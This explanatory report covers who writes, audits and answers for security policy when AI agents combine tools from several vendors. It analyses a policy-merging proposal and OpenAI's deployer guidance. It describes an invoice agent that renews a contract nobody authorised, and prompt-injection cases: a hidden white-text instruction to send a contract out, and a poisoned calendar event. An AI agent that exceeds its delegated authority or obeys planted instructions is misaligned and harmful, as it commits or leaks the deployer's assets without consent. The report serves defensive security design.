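# Who writes, audits and answers for security policy when AI agents combine tools from many vendors

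## Why tools that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and who is involved

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task for someone. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Companies give agents tools from many makers, including their own engineers and outside vendors. Even if every tool passes a security review, the agent can still use several of them to do something that nobody approved. Compositional security is security that holds when tools are used together, not only for each tool alone. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists it as an open research problem.

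The problem is organizational as much as technical. The makers of different tools may not know about each other, and the company that combines the tools may not have written any of them. When two tools together leak a document, each maker can truthfully report that its own tool worked as designed.

### Agents, tools and the protocol between them

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This accumulated text is the model's context. Most problems with combined tools arise because whatever a tool returns goes into the context, and the model can copy anything in the context into a later request.

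A combination is the set of tools available to one agent at the same time, and a chain is the sequence of tool calls the agent actually makes. People choose the combination in advance, but the model generates the chain as it works, and the chain may differ between runs of the same task.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP server offers one or more tools. The application that runs the agent, such as a desktop assistant or a coding program, is called the host. It opens a separate connection to each server.

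Under the current specification, described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full conversation, controls what passes between servers and enforces the security boundaries. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it also means that a vendor who builds a server cannot learn, from inside it, what else the agent can reach. The same page lists "highly composable" servers as a design goal, so the protocol makes tools easy to combine without giving any server a view of the combination.

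Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

This arrangement is riskier because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in material it reads for an instruction. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to fetch the latest contract and send it to a certain address, written in white text on a web page's white background. A person wouldn't notice it, but an agent summarizing the page would read it and might obey. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), attributes the weakness to the way language models work, because they do not distinguish data from instructions.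 It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into acting for them. Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported the centre's warning that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. Whoever sets rules for an agent's tools should therefore assume that the agent will sometimes follow instructions from outsiders.

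### Two tools that pass review

A tool policy is a machine-readable statement of what data a tool may handle, where it may send data and which controls apply. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a Microsoft paper (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026), describes a catalog of such policies written for testing. The catalog sorts data into four levels, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted, and takes its controls from a standard catalog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Four of its entries are enough to show how tools that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

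| Tool | Most sensitive data it handles | Direction of data | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Confidential | Internal only | Access enforcement, information flow enforcement |
| HTTP client | Public | Outbound | Boundary protection, protection of data in transit |
| Database query | Confidential | Internal only | Access enforcement, least privilege |
| Planning | Internal | Internal only | Access enforcement |

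The first two rows cover the file reader and the HTTP client, a web client that fetches pages and can post data to them. A reviewer of the file reader will ask whether it opens only the folders it should, checks permissions, and sends anything outside. It passes because it sends nothing outside. A reviewer of the web client will ask what company data it holds, and since it holds none, it also passes.

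An agent with both tools can call the file reader on an internal document, which puts the document's text in the model's context, and then use the web client to post that text to an outside address. The file reader's "internal only" description is still true, because it passed its output only to the agent. The web client posted the text it received and could not detect where it had come from. Schneider and colleagues use this pair as their opening example because neither tool breaks a rule.

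A document can leak without an attacker. Suppose an employee asks the agent to polish an internal report, and the model posts the whole report to a free grammar website to check it. The report has leaked even though nobody intended harm. An attacker can cause a leak more directly by hiding an instruction on a web page to send a particular document to a particular address.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. In a March 2026 blog post, contributors to the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain the idea with a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The demonstration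 is slightly weaker evidence about combinations than it appears because, as the contributors note, a single injected instruction can make an agent that runs arbitrary code leak data, whichever other tools it has. They say the protocol makes tools easier to combine. Users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. For example, the safety of a tool that searches email depends on what the agent can do with the results.

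Compositional failures can also expose data inside the company, as the last two rows of the table show. The database tool handles Confidential data, for which the policy demands least privilege, meaning that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. The planning tool stores task lists and similar data. Its policy covers data up to Internal, and its only control is access enforcement, the basic check that a caller has permission. Each tool has the controls required for the data it was meant to handle. But if the agent looks up salaries and then writes a task list that quotes them, Confidential figures end up in a tool without the controls they require, and everyone who may open the task list can read them. A filter on outgoing traffic would not catch this, because the data never left the company.

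### What a review of each tool leaves out

Reviewing each tool separately is attractive because the work grows in proportion to the number of tools, while the number of possible chains grows much faster. Suppose a deployer, the organization that puts an agent to work and chooses its tools, gives one agent fifteen tools. They need fifteen reviews, but they can form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered chains of two different tools and 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 chains of three. A sixteenth tool needs only one more review, but it adds 30 two-step chains and 630 three-step chains.

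The order of tool calls matters because an agent can leak a document if it posts after reading it, but not if it posts before. The figures are low because they leave out chains that use a tool twice, and real agents often repeat tools.

Most chains are harmless, though, and a sensible reviewer would group the tools before checking anything. If two of the fifteen tools read confidential material and three can send data out, only six pairs could pass confidential material directly to the outside, and one person could check them in a morning. This shortcut depends on someone having labelled the fifteen tools correctly, and it misses longer routes in which a harmless-looking third tool stores the text in between.

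Even a complete list of tool pairs would not be enough to prevent breaches, because the same pair can be safe in one session and cause a breach in the next. A file reader with permission for Confidential data might open only public brochures in one session and a salary table in another. Someone reviewing the pair before the agent runs knows what the file reader could open but not what it will open, so they must either forbid the useful case or allow the harmful one.

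The reviewer also cannot find the connection by reading the code. Neither tool calls the other, so the link is not in any source file, and the model creates it only at run time (Zha, Li and colleagues, *Agent Smith in Action*, 2026). In one set of tests that Schneider and colleagues cite, 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities in agent applications needed more than one tool.

Computer scientists met this difficulty in the 1980s, when they tried to build military systems that hold secrets at several levels. One property they wanted was noninterference, which means that nothing users at the High level do can change what users at the Low level see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that systems that each have this property can lose it when they are connected. Ross Anderson gives a small example in the chapter *Multilevel Security* of the textbook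 *Security Engineering* (2020). A device takes two secret inputs, H1 and H2, and scrambles them with a random key R. It releases the result on a public output, L = H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R, and sends a copy of the key to a secret output, H3. Here ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, so adding the same bit twice cancels it. Alone, the device is provably secure, since nobody can undo the scrambling without the key. But if someone connects H3 back to H2, the public output becomes H1 ⊕ R ⊕ R, which equals the secret input H1. The leak comes from feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no feedback, and gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even when there is. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a different property, restrictiveness, that does survive connection. These theorems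 concern exactly specified machines and prove nothing about a particular agent. But they show that secure parts don't guarantee a secure whole, and agents have a lot of feedback, because the result of every call returns to the model and can go into the next one.

### The parties and their three decisions

At least seven parties influence what an agent does with its tools. In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles.

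| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves, including how easily injected text misleads it | Which tools and data a customer will connect |
| Host platform | The application that runs the agent, its connections and its requests for approval | How sensitive the deployer's documents are |
| Tool developer, in-house or at a vendor | The tool's code and description | The other tools in the combination |
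| Deployer's central security team | Data classification and the rules for the whole organization | The inner workings of each tool |
| Deployer's platform team | The shared systems on which agents run, and their logs | Why a department needs a given workflow |
| Business owner | The purpose of the agent and the decision to use it | How data moves between its tools |
| Auditor | The independent check that people followed the rules | Anything that nobody recorded |

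The right-hand column shows why responsibility for the leaked document is so hard to assign. The host offers the nearest thing to a full view of the combination, but its maker does not know that the file was a confidential contract. The central security team knows what a confidential contract is, but may not know that a department added a web client last week.

Companies also appear in more than one row. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic all take part in the MCP group that works on tool descriptions, and the Model Context Protocol contributors note that all of them build both hosts and servers. A deployer may therefore buy the model, the host and half the tools from one supplier and the rest from a dozen others. The protocol will not determine who does what. Its July 2026 revision moves critical security responsibilities onto developers and platform operators,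 according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

The deployer has to decide who writes the security policy for each tool, who audits combinations of tools, and who answers for a failure. The tool's developer knows best what the tool does, while the deployer knows what its own data are worth, and the Microsoft proposal would divide the writing between tool developers and a central security team. For audits, the deployer has to decide who reviews the whole set of tools before an agent gets them, and who reviews it again when a vendor changes one. Answering for a failure includes stopping the agent, repairing the damage and paying for it. An organization can settle one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, it might have an excellent policy for every tool but nobody responsible for comparing the policies.

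### Who answers for agents now

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that publishes security guidance, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports their answers on who bears responsibility when an agent takes an unintended or undesired action. Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% named development or engineering, and 18% named business or product owners. Another 9% said that several teams share the responsibility, 6% named the person who had set the agent to work, and 15% did not know.

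Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the alliance's analysts, who then analyzed the answers themselves. Aembit has a commercial interest in the finding that nobody clearly owns agent access, because its product promises central control of that access. The sample is also small. The two most common answers differ by about seven people, too few to show whether security teams or engineers are blamed more often. The survey is better evidence that organizations differ widely, since less than a third of respondents chose any one answer.

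On a separate question about who decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and 9% the specialists who manage identities and access, while another 9% saw no clear owner. Security and IT together thus account for 47% of answers about who decides on access, but only 28% of answers to the first question, about who answers for misbehavior. The two questions offered different choices, which may explain part of the difference. If the rest is real, then in a fair number of organizations the team that grants access is not the one that answers for misbehavior.

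Assigning responsibility also requires knowing what the agent did, which many organizations have trouble establishing. Baron found that 68% could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. The accounts that agents use are a likely reason. 43% of organizations let agents work through shared or generic accounts, and 31% let them act under a human user's identity (respondents could pick more than one answer). If the leaked contract went out under an employee's name, investigators may well start with that employee.

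The survey covered identity and access, and Baron gives no figure for who checks combinations of tools. The answers on responsibility also don't include vendors. They add up to the whole sample, allowing for rounding, and every party named either works inside the deployer or was using its agent. The survey therefore doesn't show what these organizations would do if the tool that failed belonged to another company.

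## The view that tool developers should write policies under central minimums

In July 2026 Schneider and colleagues proposed the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, software that merges the policies of all the tools an agent asks for and decides whether the agent may have them together. Every tool needs a policy, which Schneider and colleagues would have the tool's developer write. A central security team would set minimum restrictions that developers could tighten but not loosen.

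### The case for dividing the work

The people who built a tool usually know best what data it reads and what it can do to the outside world. A central reviewer new to the tool could easily miss, for example, that it saves copies of query results in a shared folder. But developers also want their tools to run without interruption, which gives them a reason to write permissive policies. Developers working alone would probably write well-informed policies that are too loose, while a central team working alone would write strict ones that contain mistakes about what the tools do.

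Schneider and colleagues therefore split the work between a central team and the tool developers. The central team is responsible for the policy minimums, the audit, and a shared vocabulary made up of data sensitivity levels and a catalog of controls. Each developer describes one tool in that vocabulary. The vocabulary has to be shared because software can only compare two policies if "Confidential" means the same thing in both.

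They present this split as an assumption of their model. They ran the algorithm on a catalog of 32 tools and 16 policies, but did not test the split in an organization where separate teams wrote the policies. The nearest experience comes from cloud computing. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, describes central teams that used to write the access rules for every application. These teams became a bottleneck, and with hundreds of applications they lacked the context to write good rules. Under the newer arrangement, developers write the permissions for their own applications and the central team writes a boundary. An application gets only the permissions that both allow, according to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*. If a developer grants a program access to every storage folder but the boundary leaves out the sensitive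 ones, the program can open only the others. The central team can also prevent developers from creating permissions without a boundary or editing the boundary.

This precedent supports divided authorship, though it comes from a company explaining its own product. It is weaker evidence about combinations of tools, because a boundary limits what one program may do without accounting for what two could do together.

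A central minimum is also only useful if the teams it covers can't bypass it. In Microsoft's *Policy Composition*, a tutorial for an open-source toolkit, a company's security chief forbids exports of personal data, a platform team requires approval for outside web requests, and an application team adds rules for a customer service agent. If the application team writes a rule with the same name to allow the exports, the software drops it and logs a warning. The lowest layer in this example belongs to the team that runs the agent, not to the makers of its tools. In *Folder-Level Governance Policy Scoping*, Siddique (2026) drafted an extension that gives each folder of a code base its own policy. A folder's policy cannot override a ban from a higher level, but the line "inherit: false" stops the software from loading the higher-level policies at all. In one of Siddique's examples, a test folder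 uses that line, so the company-wide ban on running system commands no longer applies there. An isolated test area may well deserve an exemption, but the draft lets whoever writes the folder's policy grant it.

### How the Compositor merges policies

Each tool policy has six parts, and the Compositor has a fixed rule for merging each of them.

| Part of the policy | What it states | How the parts combine |
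|---|---|---|
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool may handle | Maximum: the highest level applies |
| Controls | Required safeguards, each at a level such as Restrict or Deny | All of them apply, each at its strictest level |
| Network zones | Where in the network the tool may operate | Intersection: only zones that every tool allows |
| Direction of data | Internal only, or outbound | Outbound if any tool is outbound |
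| Transmission ban | Whether data must stay inside the company | A ban in any policy covers the session |
| Session lifetime | Hours until permission expires | Minimum: the shortest lifetime applies |

The merging takes place when the agent requests its tools, before any of them runs. It has four steps.

1. The Compositor gathers the policies of the requested tools.
2. It resolves the controls. If boundary protection stands at Restrict in one policy and at Deny in another, Deny applies to the whole session.
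3. It composes the data flow, which gives the session one classification and one direction, and looks for conflicts between tools.
4. It tests every control at Deny level against the composed data flow. If the session includes an outbound tool and its classification is above Public, a Deny control on boundaries or information flow leads to rejection.

The last step catches conflicts that checking the controls or the data flow alone would miss. If the tools pass, the agent receives a token with the shortest lifetime set for any of them, and the merged policy governs the session. An auditor then reads one policy per session instead of fifteen.

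The Compositor has two modes. Clearance mode, the default, requires every tool to have a classification at least as high as the highest in the session, so in practice all the tools must share one level. Schneider and colleagues intend this mode for regulated settings. Taint mode, which is for work that mixes levels, skips the clearance check and relies on the remaining checks to keep anything above Public away from outbound tools. In the test catalog, clearance mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and taint mode blocked 42.5%.

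### One request, worked by hand

Suppose a team wants an agent that looks up figures in a database, writes a task list and posts it on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the catalog, the database tool is rated Confidential, is internal only, lasts 24 hours, and requires access enforcement and least privilege. The planning tool is rated Internal, is internal only, lasts 48 hours, and requires access enforcement. The Slack tool is rated Public, is outbound, lasts 48 hours, and requires boundary protection, which the catalog sets to Deny by default.

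The highest of the three levels is Confidential, and the shortest lifetime is 24 hours. The session is outbound because Slack is outbound, and all three controls apply, with boundary protection set to Deny. None of the policies contains a transmission ban. In clearance mode, the request fails because Planning and Slack are both below Confidential. Taint mode skips that comparison, but the request still fails because the session is Confidential and outbound, with a Deny control on its boundary.

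| Request | Clearance mode | Taint mode | Who may make this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Planning and Slack | Blocked | Blocked | (the original request) |
| The same without Slack | Blocked, since Planning is below Confidential | Allowed for 24 hours | The team that configures the agent |
| Without Slack, and with Planning raised to Confidential | Allowed for 24 hours | Allowed for 24 hours | Planning's developer, within the central team's rules |

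Dropping Slack needs nobody's permission, because asking for fewer tools doesn't change any policy. Schneider and colleagues call switching modes a deployment-time decision. The central team should probably make it, because a switch changes the verdict for many tool combinations.

Taint mode allows the database and planning tools to be used together, which can put salary figures in a widely readable task list. The merged policy includes least privilege, but it governs a session of at most 24 hours, and the list remains afterwards. Taint mode keeps the figures inside the company but does little to limit who there can read them, whereas clearance mode would have prevented this exposure.

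In the last row of the table, raising Planning from Internal to Confidential counts as tightening, so a floor would permit it. In clearance mode, however, a higher classification also lets a tool join more sensitive sessions. The clearance check compares only levels, so the catalog's file reader may run alongside the database tool even though the file reader's policy doesn't include least privilege. Planning's developer could therefore gain access to Confidential sessions by changing one word, without adding any safeguard. To prevent this, the central team would have to approve upward changes as well, or specify which controls each level requires.

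Raising the level would also cause a problem for other teams. The catalog's wiki reader, which has the level Internal, works with Planning in clearance mode today but would stop doing so after the change. Planning's developer could avoid this by offering two versions of the tool, one for each level, but would then have to maintain both.

A similar change would not be enough for Slack. If its developer raised it to Confidential, it would pass the clearance check but fail on boundary protection. Someone would also have to relax that control from Deny, and central minimums are meant to prevent that kind of change.

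### Tracing a denial to its owner

When the Compositor rejects a request, it records which rule in which tool's policy caused the rejection. For the original request in taint mode, it would record boundary protection in Slack's policy. The team that wanted the agent can then contact that policy's owner directly instead of questioning everyone who built a tool.

That team has the strongest reason to get the rule changed, but under the proposal only the owner of the blocking policy can relax it. This restriction makes sense because every agent that uses the tool depends on the same policy. A change that helps one team loosens the rule for all of them, and a team under deadline pressure is badly placed to judge the effect on the others. If the rule is already at the central minimum, the tool's developer cannot relax it either, and the request has to go to the central team.

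Conflicts between levels are harder to trace to a single policy. When clearance mode rejects the database and planning tools, the cause is the difference between their levels, and each policy may be reasonable. The planning team could add least privilege and raise its tool's level, or the database team could offer a second tool that reads only less sensitive tables. The record does not show which team should make the change. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that tracing narrows the search from the whole organization to a few parties. They also note that the algorithm cannot distinguish a block that prevented a leak from one caused by a coarse policy, so people have to make that judgment.

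The arrangement assumes that a tool's owner will respond to requests for policy changes. A colleague in the same company probably will, but an outside vendor with thousands of customers may have little reason to revise a policy just because one customer's agent failed to start.

### Stricter rules and wider reach

Schneider and colleagues' main formal result, the monotonicity invariant, is that adding a tool never loosens any part of the merged policy for the tools already there. This holds because adding a value cannot lower a maximum or raise a minimum, and adding a set cannot enlarge an intersection.

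They conclude from this that once a reviewer has approved a chain, anyone who adds a tool needs a judgment only on the new tool's contribution, not a fresh audit of the whole chain. That would save a great deal of work, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the invariant.

A session with only the database tool is Confidential and internal, lasts 24 hours, and requires access enforcement and least privilege. Adding Planning in taint mode changes none of these terms, because Planning's only control is already required, its level is lower and its lifetime is longer. The invariant holds exactly, but the agent now has somewhere to write salary figures. A reviewer who looked only at what Planning added to the rules would miss this problem. To find it, the reviewer has to look at the chain again and check what Planning might do with the database's output.

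*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the general form of this problem. Let cl(A) be everything an agent can eventually reach by combining the capabilities in a set A. If B contains A, then cl(B) contains cl(A), so adding capabilities never shrinks what an agent can reach. Spera's smallest example has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and a forbidden one, f, that requires both. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks and found steps with joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of them. This shows that such requirements are common, but they were ordinary dependencies rather than attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

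Adding a tool thus leaves the rules at least as strict and the agent's reach at least as wide. The invariant covers only the rules, so adding a tool can raise or lower the overall risk. The algorithm merges the policies of the whole set every time, so it is not at fault, but it would be a mistake to let human reviewers examine less than the whole set because of the invariant.

Approving tools two at a time can also fail. Suppose a company has office, cloud and laboratory network zones. One tool may run in the office or the cloud, another in the cloud or the laboratory, and a third in the laboratory or the office. Any two tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three, so a committee that approved every pair would have approved a set that cannot run together. The Compositor would detect the conflict because it intersects all the zones at once. The conflict would keep the session from starting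 but would not cause a leak.

Schneider and colleagues single out zones as the reason a set of tools can fail even when every pair in it passes, but the test of Deny controls can also produce this result on its own. This requires data above Public, an outbound tool and a Deny control. Suppose the data comes from a Confidential internal tool, the outbound connection from a Public messaging tool with boundary protection at Restrict, and the Deny control from a Public internal tool. Every pair would pass the test, but the three together would fail it. More worryingly, one of the passing pairs is the Confidential tool and the messaging tool. A central team that adopted this design should probably fix boundary protection at Deny for every outbound tool. The test catalog in effect does this, and every set of three policies in it whose pairs were compatible was also compatible as a whole.

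### What the runtime guards catch

The checks so far use only what the policies declare, and a file reader with the level Confidential might still open a Restricted memo. The Compositor's second phase therefore follows the session while it runs. It looks up the label of each resource the agent opens, which consists of a classification and, in some cases, a transmission ban. It then updates the session's taint, a record that stays with the session after the agent has read sensitive material:

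- new level = max(current level, level of the resource)
- new ban = max(current ban, ban on the resource), where 1 means a ban and 0 means none

An agent's level is Public after it reads a public brochure, rises to Confidential after it reads a Confidential salary table, and stays Confidential when it rereads the brochure. Nothing lowers the level until the session ends.

Before each call the Compositor applies three guards, and any one of them ends the session:

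- The session already carries a transmission ban, and the requested tool is outbound.
- The resource the agent is opening carries a ban, and the session includes an outbound tool.
- The merged tool policies contain a ban, and the requested tool is outbound.

All three depend on a ban, and none compares the session's level with the outbound tool's level, so as written they do not stop Confidential data that carries no ban from leaving. Suppose an agent has a web client and the Slack tool. Both are Public, so the first phase allows them together in either mode. The web client opens a page on the company's internal network that is labeled Confidential with no ban, and the session's level rises to Confidential. The agent can still post the page's contents to Slack, because there is no ban in the session, on the page or in either tool's policy.

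This is close to the main case the guards exist for. In the catalog, a session that mixes policies and passes the first phase has either no outbound tools or only Public ones. The guards have nothing to stop if there are no outbound tools. They matter when a Public tool handles something more sensitive than the level declared in its policy, and the outcome then depends entirely on whether someone attached a ban.

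Schneider and colleagues illustrate the guards with three sessions. In one, an agent queries salary data that carries a ban and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the guards end the session. But if the tools have the policies the catalog gives them, the first phase would have rejected all three sessions in both modes, because each uses an internal tool at Confidential or above together with an outbound one. That includes the harmless session that ends with a summary on Slack. So the examples explain the guards well enough, but they don't show the two phases working together.

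The Compositor's maintainers could probably close the gap easily by adding a guard that blocks an outbound call whenever the session's level is higher than the tool's. A deployer could instead attach a ban to everything above Public, but that relies on someone labeling every document correctly.

### Data owners as a third group of authors

A document's label determines what the runtime checks do, so whoever labels documents writes part of the security policy. Tool developers can't do this because they don't know what a customer keeps in a given spreadsheet. The central team can define "Confidential" but hasn't read the spreadsheet either. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023), in *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call the data's business owner key to classifying it.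 Compliance staff contribute the legal requirements, and the owners of the technology enforce them. ISO, NIST and other standards also make data owners responsible for classification, according to AWS's *Customer considerations for implementing data classification schemes*. Dividing policy writing between developers and a central team leaves out the people who classify the data, and the second phase can't work without their labels.

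Many organizations don't have the labels yet. Thales' *2026 Data Threat Report* (2026) surveyed more than 3,100 people in 20 countries, of whom 39% said they could classify all their data and 34% said they knew where all of it was stored. Thales sells data protection products and commissioned the survey, so it benefits from alarming answers. Still, the answers fit a more recent NIST draft, *Data Classification Practices*, in which Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) write that organizations may not know where all their data is, or how sensitive their documents and other unstructured files are.

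A deployer must therefore decide how the Compositor should treat a file with no label. Unlabeled secrets can leave if it treats the file as Public, but many agents will stop working on the first day if it treats the file as Restricted. Someone also has to label what agents produce, because taint lasts only as long as the session. An agent that opens yesterday's task list in a new session starts from whatever label the list has. The software could give each output the level of the session that produced it, but over time this would push more and more files towards the top of the scale.

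Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use up to April 2026 and found that none let users label data or tools for trust. Eight research papers proposed ways for people to do this. The finding does not cover labels that a platform applies internally without showing them to users, as Salesforce's does.

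The same survey, by Wang and colleagues, gives some support to having developers write policies. Of 13 research papers on written policies, nine expect developers or administrators to write them and only one relies on security experts. But "developer" often means the person who builds the agent application, who may never have seen the code of its tools. In four of the papers, a language model drafts the rules and a person reviews them, but none of the 21 systems used this approach.

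*ActGov* (2026) describes a newer version of that approach. A model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks that expose overly strict rules, and attacks that got through. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, then looks for cases where the rules would violate a stated security requirement. Administrators confirm the rules only after this process has settled. This would spare developers much of the writing and might weaken the pull towards permissive policies, since the model isn't trying to ship a product. But the solver can only check requirements that somebody has stated. Drafting also takes skill, whether a developer or a model does it. In tests reported in *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a related system blocked 100% of attacks with tool descriptions written by experts and 27.3% with naive ones.

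Tools from outside vendors are hard to describe in the shared vocabulary. A vendor can truthfully say that its tool sends data to the vendor's servers, but it cannot say whether a customer's "Confidential" level permits that. Newhouse and colleagues found a similar difficulty with data that passes between companies, because many industries have no common standard for classifying it. They advise the receiving organization to classify the data again, even when the sender has supplied labels. Tool policies probably need a similar step, in which someone at the deployer translates the vendor's description into the deployer's own levels so that the Compositor can compare it with anything else.

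## The view that the deploying organization should own every combination

On a second view, the deployer should review every combination of tools and answer for what the agent does with it, as well as translate vendors' descriptions into its own data levels. The deployer chooses the tools, connects them to its data and gives the agent its task, whereas no vendor knows all three.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, takes this position. It states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI does not specify whether this means doing the security work, paying for the damage, or both, though most of the guide is about the security work.

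### An invoice agent that renews a contract

OpenAI's main example is an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to do that.

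Suppose the payment tool allows payments of up to $5,000 to vendors on an approved list, and the renewal costs $1,200. The tool checks the vendor and the amount, then pays. An employee would probably recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules cover only invoices. But the agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task. Every component permitted the payment even though the organization never authorized the contract.

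This example involves no data leak, so the merged policies that Schneider and colleagues propose would not help. Those policies don't state what the agent is for. The payment tool's developer couldn't add that either, because the same tool might serve both an invoice agent that isn't allowed to sign contracts and a purchasing agent that is. Some of the rules that matter depend on the task, which only the deployer sets. This seems to be the best argument for making the deployer responsible for combinations.

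OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and add an approval step that the agent cannot bypass. For example, the payment system could require every payment to match a purchase order that a person has approved. Routine invoices would go through, while the renewal would go to a person because it has no purchase order. Even this simple rule takes some knowledge of the business, because the renewal might match last year's purchase order for the subscription if that order is still open. Someone in finance might think of that, but a security engineer probably wouldn't.

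OpenAI suggests comparing deployments by what an agent can reach, how much harm remains possible with the controls in place, and the "maximum completed effect". The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the invoice agent, this is a signed contract if there is no approval step and a routine payment if there is one. A reviewer can only work it out by considering the tools, permissions and approval steps together.

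Another of OpenAI's agents summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send by that route, but the agent has already read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another tool. The deployer therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

### The jobs this creates

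OpenAI wants deployers to keep an inventory of their agents, including pilots. Each entry lists an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. A separate registry lists approved capabilities (the things tools can do), along with each one's owner, its expected effect, and the agents allowed to use it. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks and records each call, and can block it to keep agents from using anything outside the registry.

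The guide names a team for some of these jobs and leaves others open. The middle column below suggests who might do each one.

| Job | Plausible team | Who does it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory of agents | Central security team | Security leaders, to whom the checklist is addressed |
| Answer for a particular agent | Business owner | Open: an "accountable owner" |
| Keep the registry of capabilities | Platform team, with an owner for each tool | Open |
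| Run the gateway | Platform team | The teams that manage agent deployments |
| Review combinations | Central security team and business owner | Open |
| Review a tool again after a change | Tool's owner, then whoever reviewed the combinations | Open: "the appropriate owner" |
| Stop an agent | Platform team | The teams that manage agent deployments, and security responders |
| Revoke its credentials | The specialists who manage identities and access | Security responders |

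The most important gap is in the review of combinations. OpenAI wants each capability reviewed "alone and in combination", and gives two examples of dangerous pairs: access to sensitive data with the ability to send it outside, and a shell, which runs system commands, with unrestricted internet access. It also wants tests of combinations to be "first-class security tests", but it gives no procedure for choosing which combinations to test and names no team to run the tests.

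It recommends starting with separate components when threat modeling, which means working out in advance how an attacker could misuse a system, because that is easier. This is sensible, but a busy team might stop there and be left with the kind of review that the file reader and the web client both passed.

Owning a combination takes both the central security team and the business owner. The security team can test whether data gets out, but may not realize that a renewal is a contract. Knowing what the agent should be allowed to commit the company to is the business owner's strength, though they usually can't run a security test. A workable division might be for the business owner to write down what the agent may and may not do, and for the security team to test the combination against that.

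Changes to tools add to the reviewing. A connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after an update, and OpenAI wants the new action blocked until someone has reviewed it. If twelve agents use a wiki reader and an update lets it post comments, the wiki reader's owner can review the comment function once. But whether comments open a new route for a leak depends on what else each agent can access, so all twelve combinations need another review, perhaps with twelve business owners. The registry at least makes these agents easy to find.

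Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate jobs. If the platform team stops the invoice agent at 10:00, a payment token the agent has already passed to another service may still work until it expires at 11:00. If the identity team revokes the agent's credentials instead, a batch of payments already under way may continue. So responders need to be able to reach both teams quickly. OpenAI recommends documenting who responds and what must happen before the agent may resume. It also recommends drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

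### Agents that a provider runs

Many companies will buy a hosted agent and may assume that the provider will do most of these jobs. OpenAI distinguishes enterprise-managed agents, which run on infrastructure the deployer controls, from platform-managed agents, which a provider runs.

| What someone has to control | Enterprise-managed agent | Platform-managed agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model service | Model provider | Provider |
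| The software and machines that run the agent | Deployer | Provider |
| Credentials | Deployer | Provider protects those it stores; deployer limits and checks the access it grants |
| Who may start the agent | Deployer | Deployer |
| Which data and applications it may use | Deployer | Deployer |
| When a person must approve an action | Deployer | Deployer |

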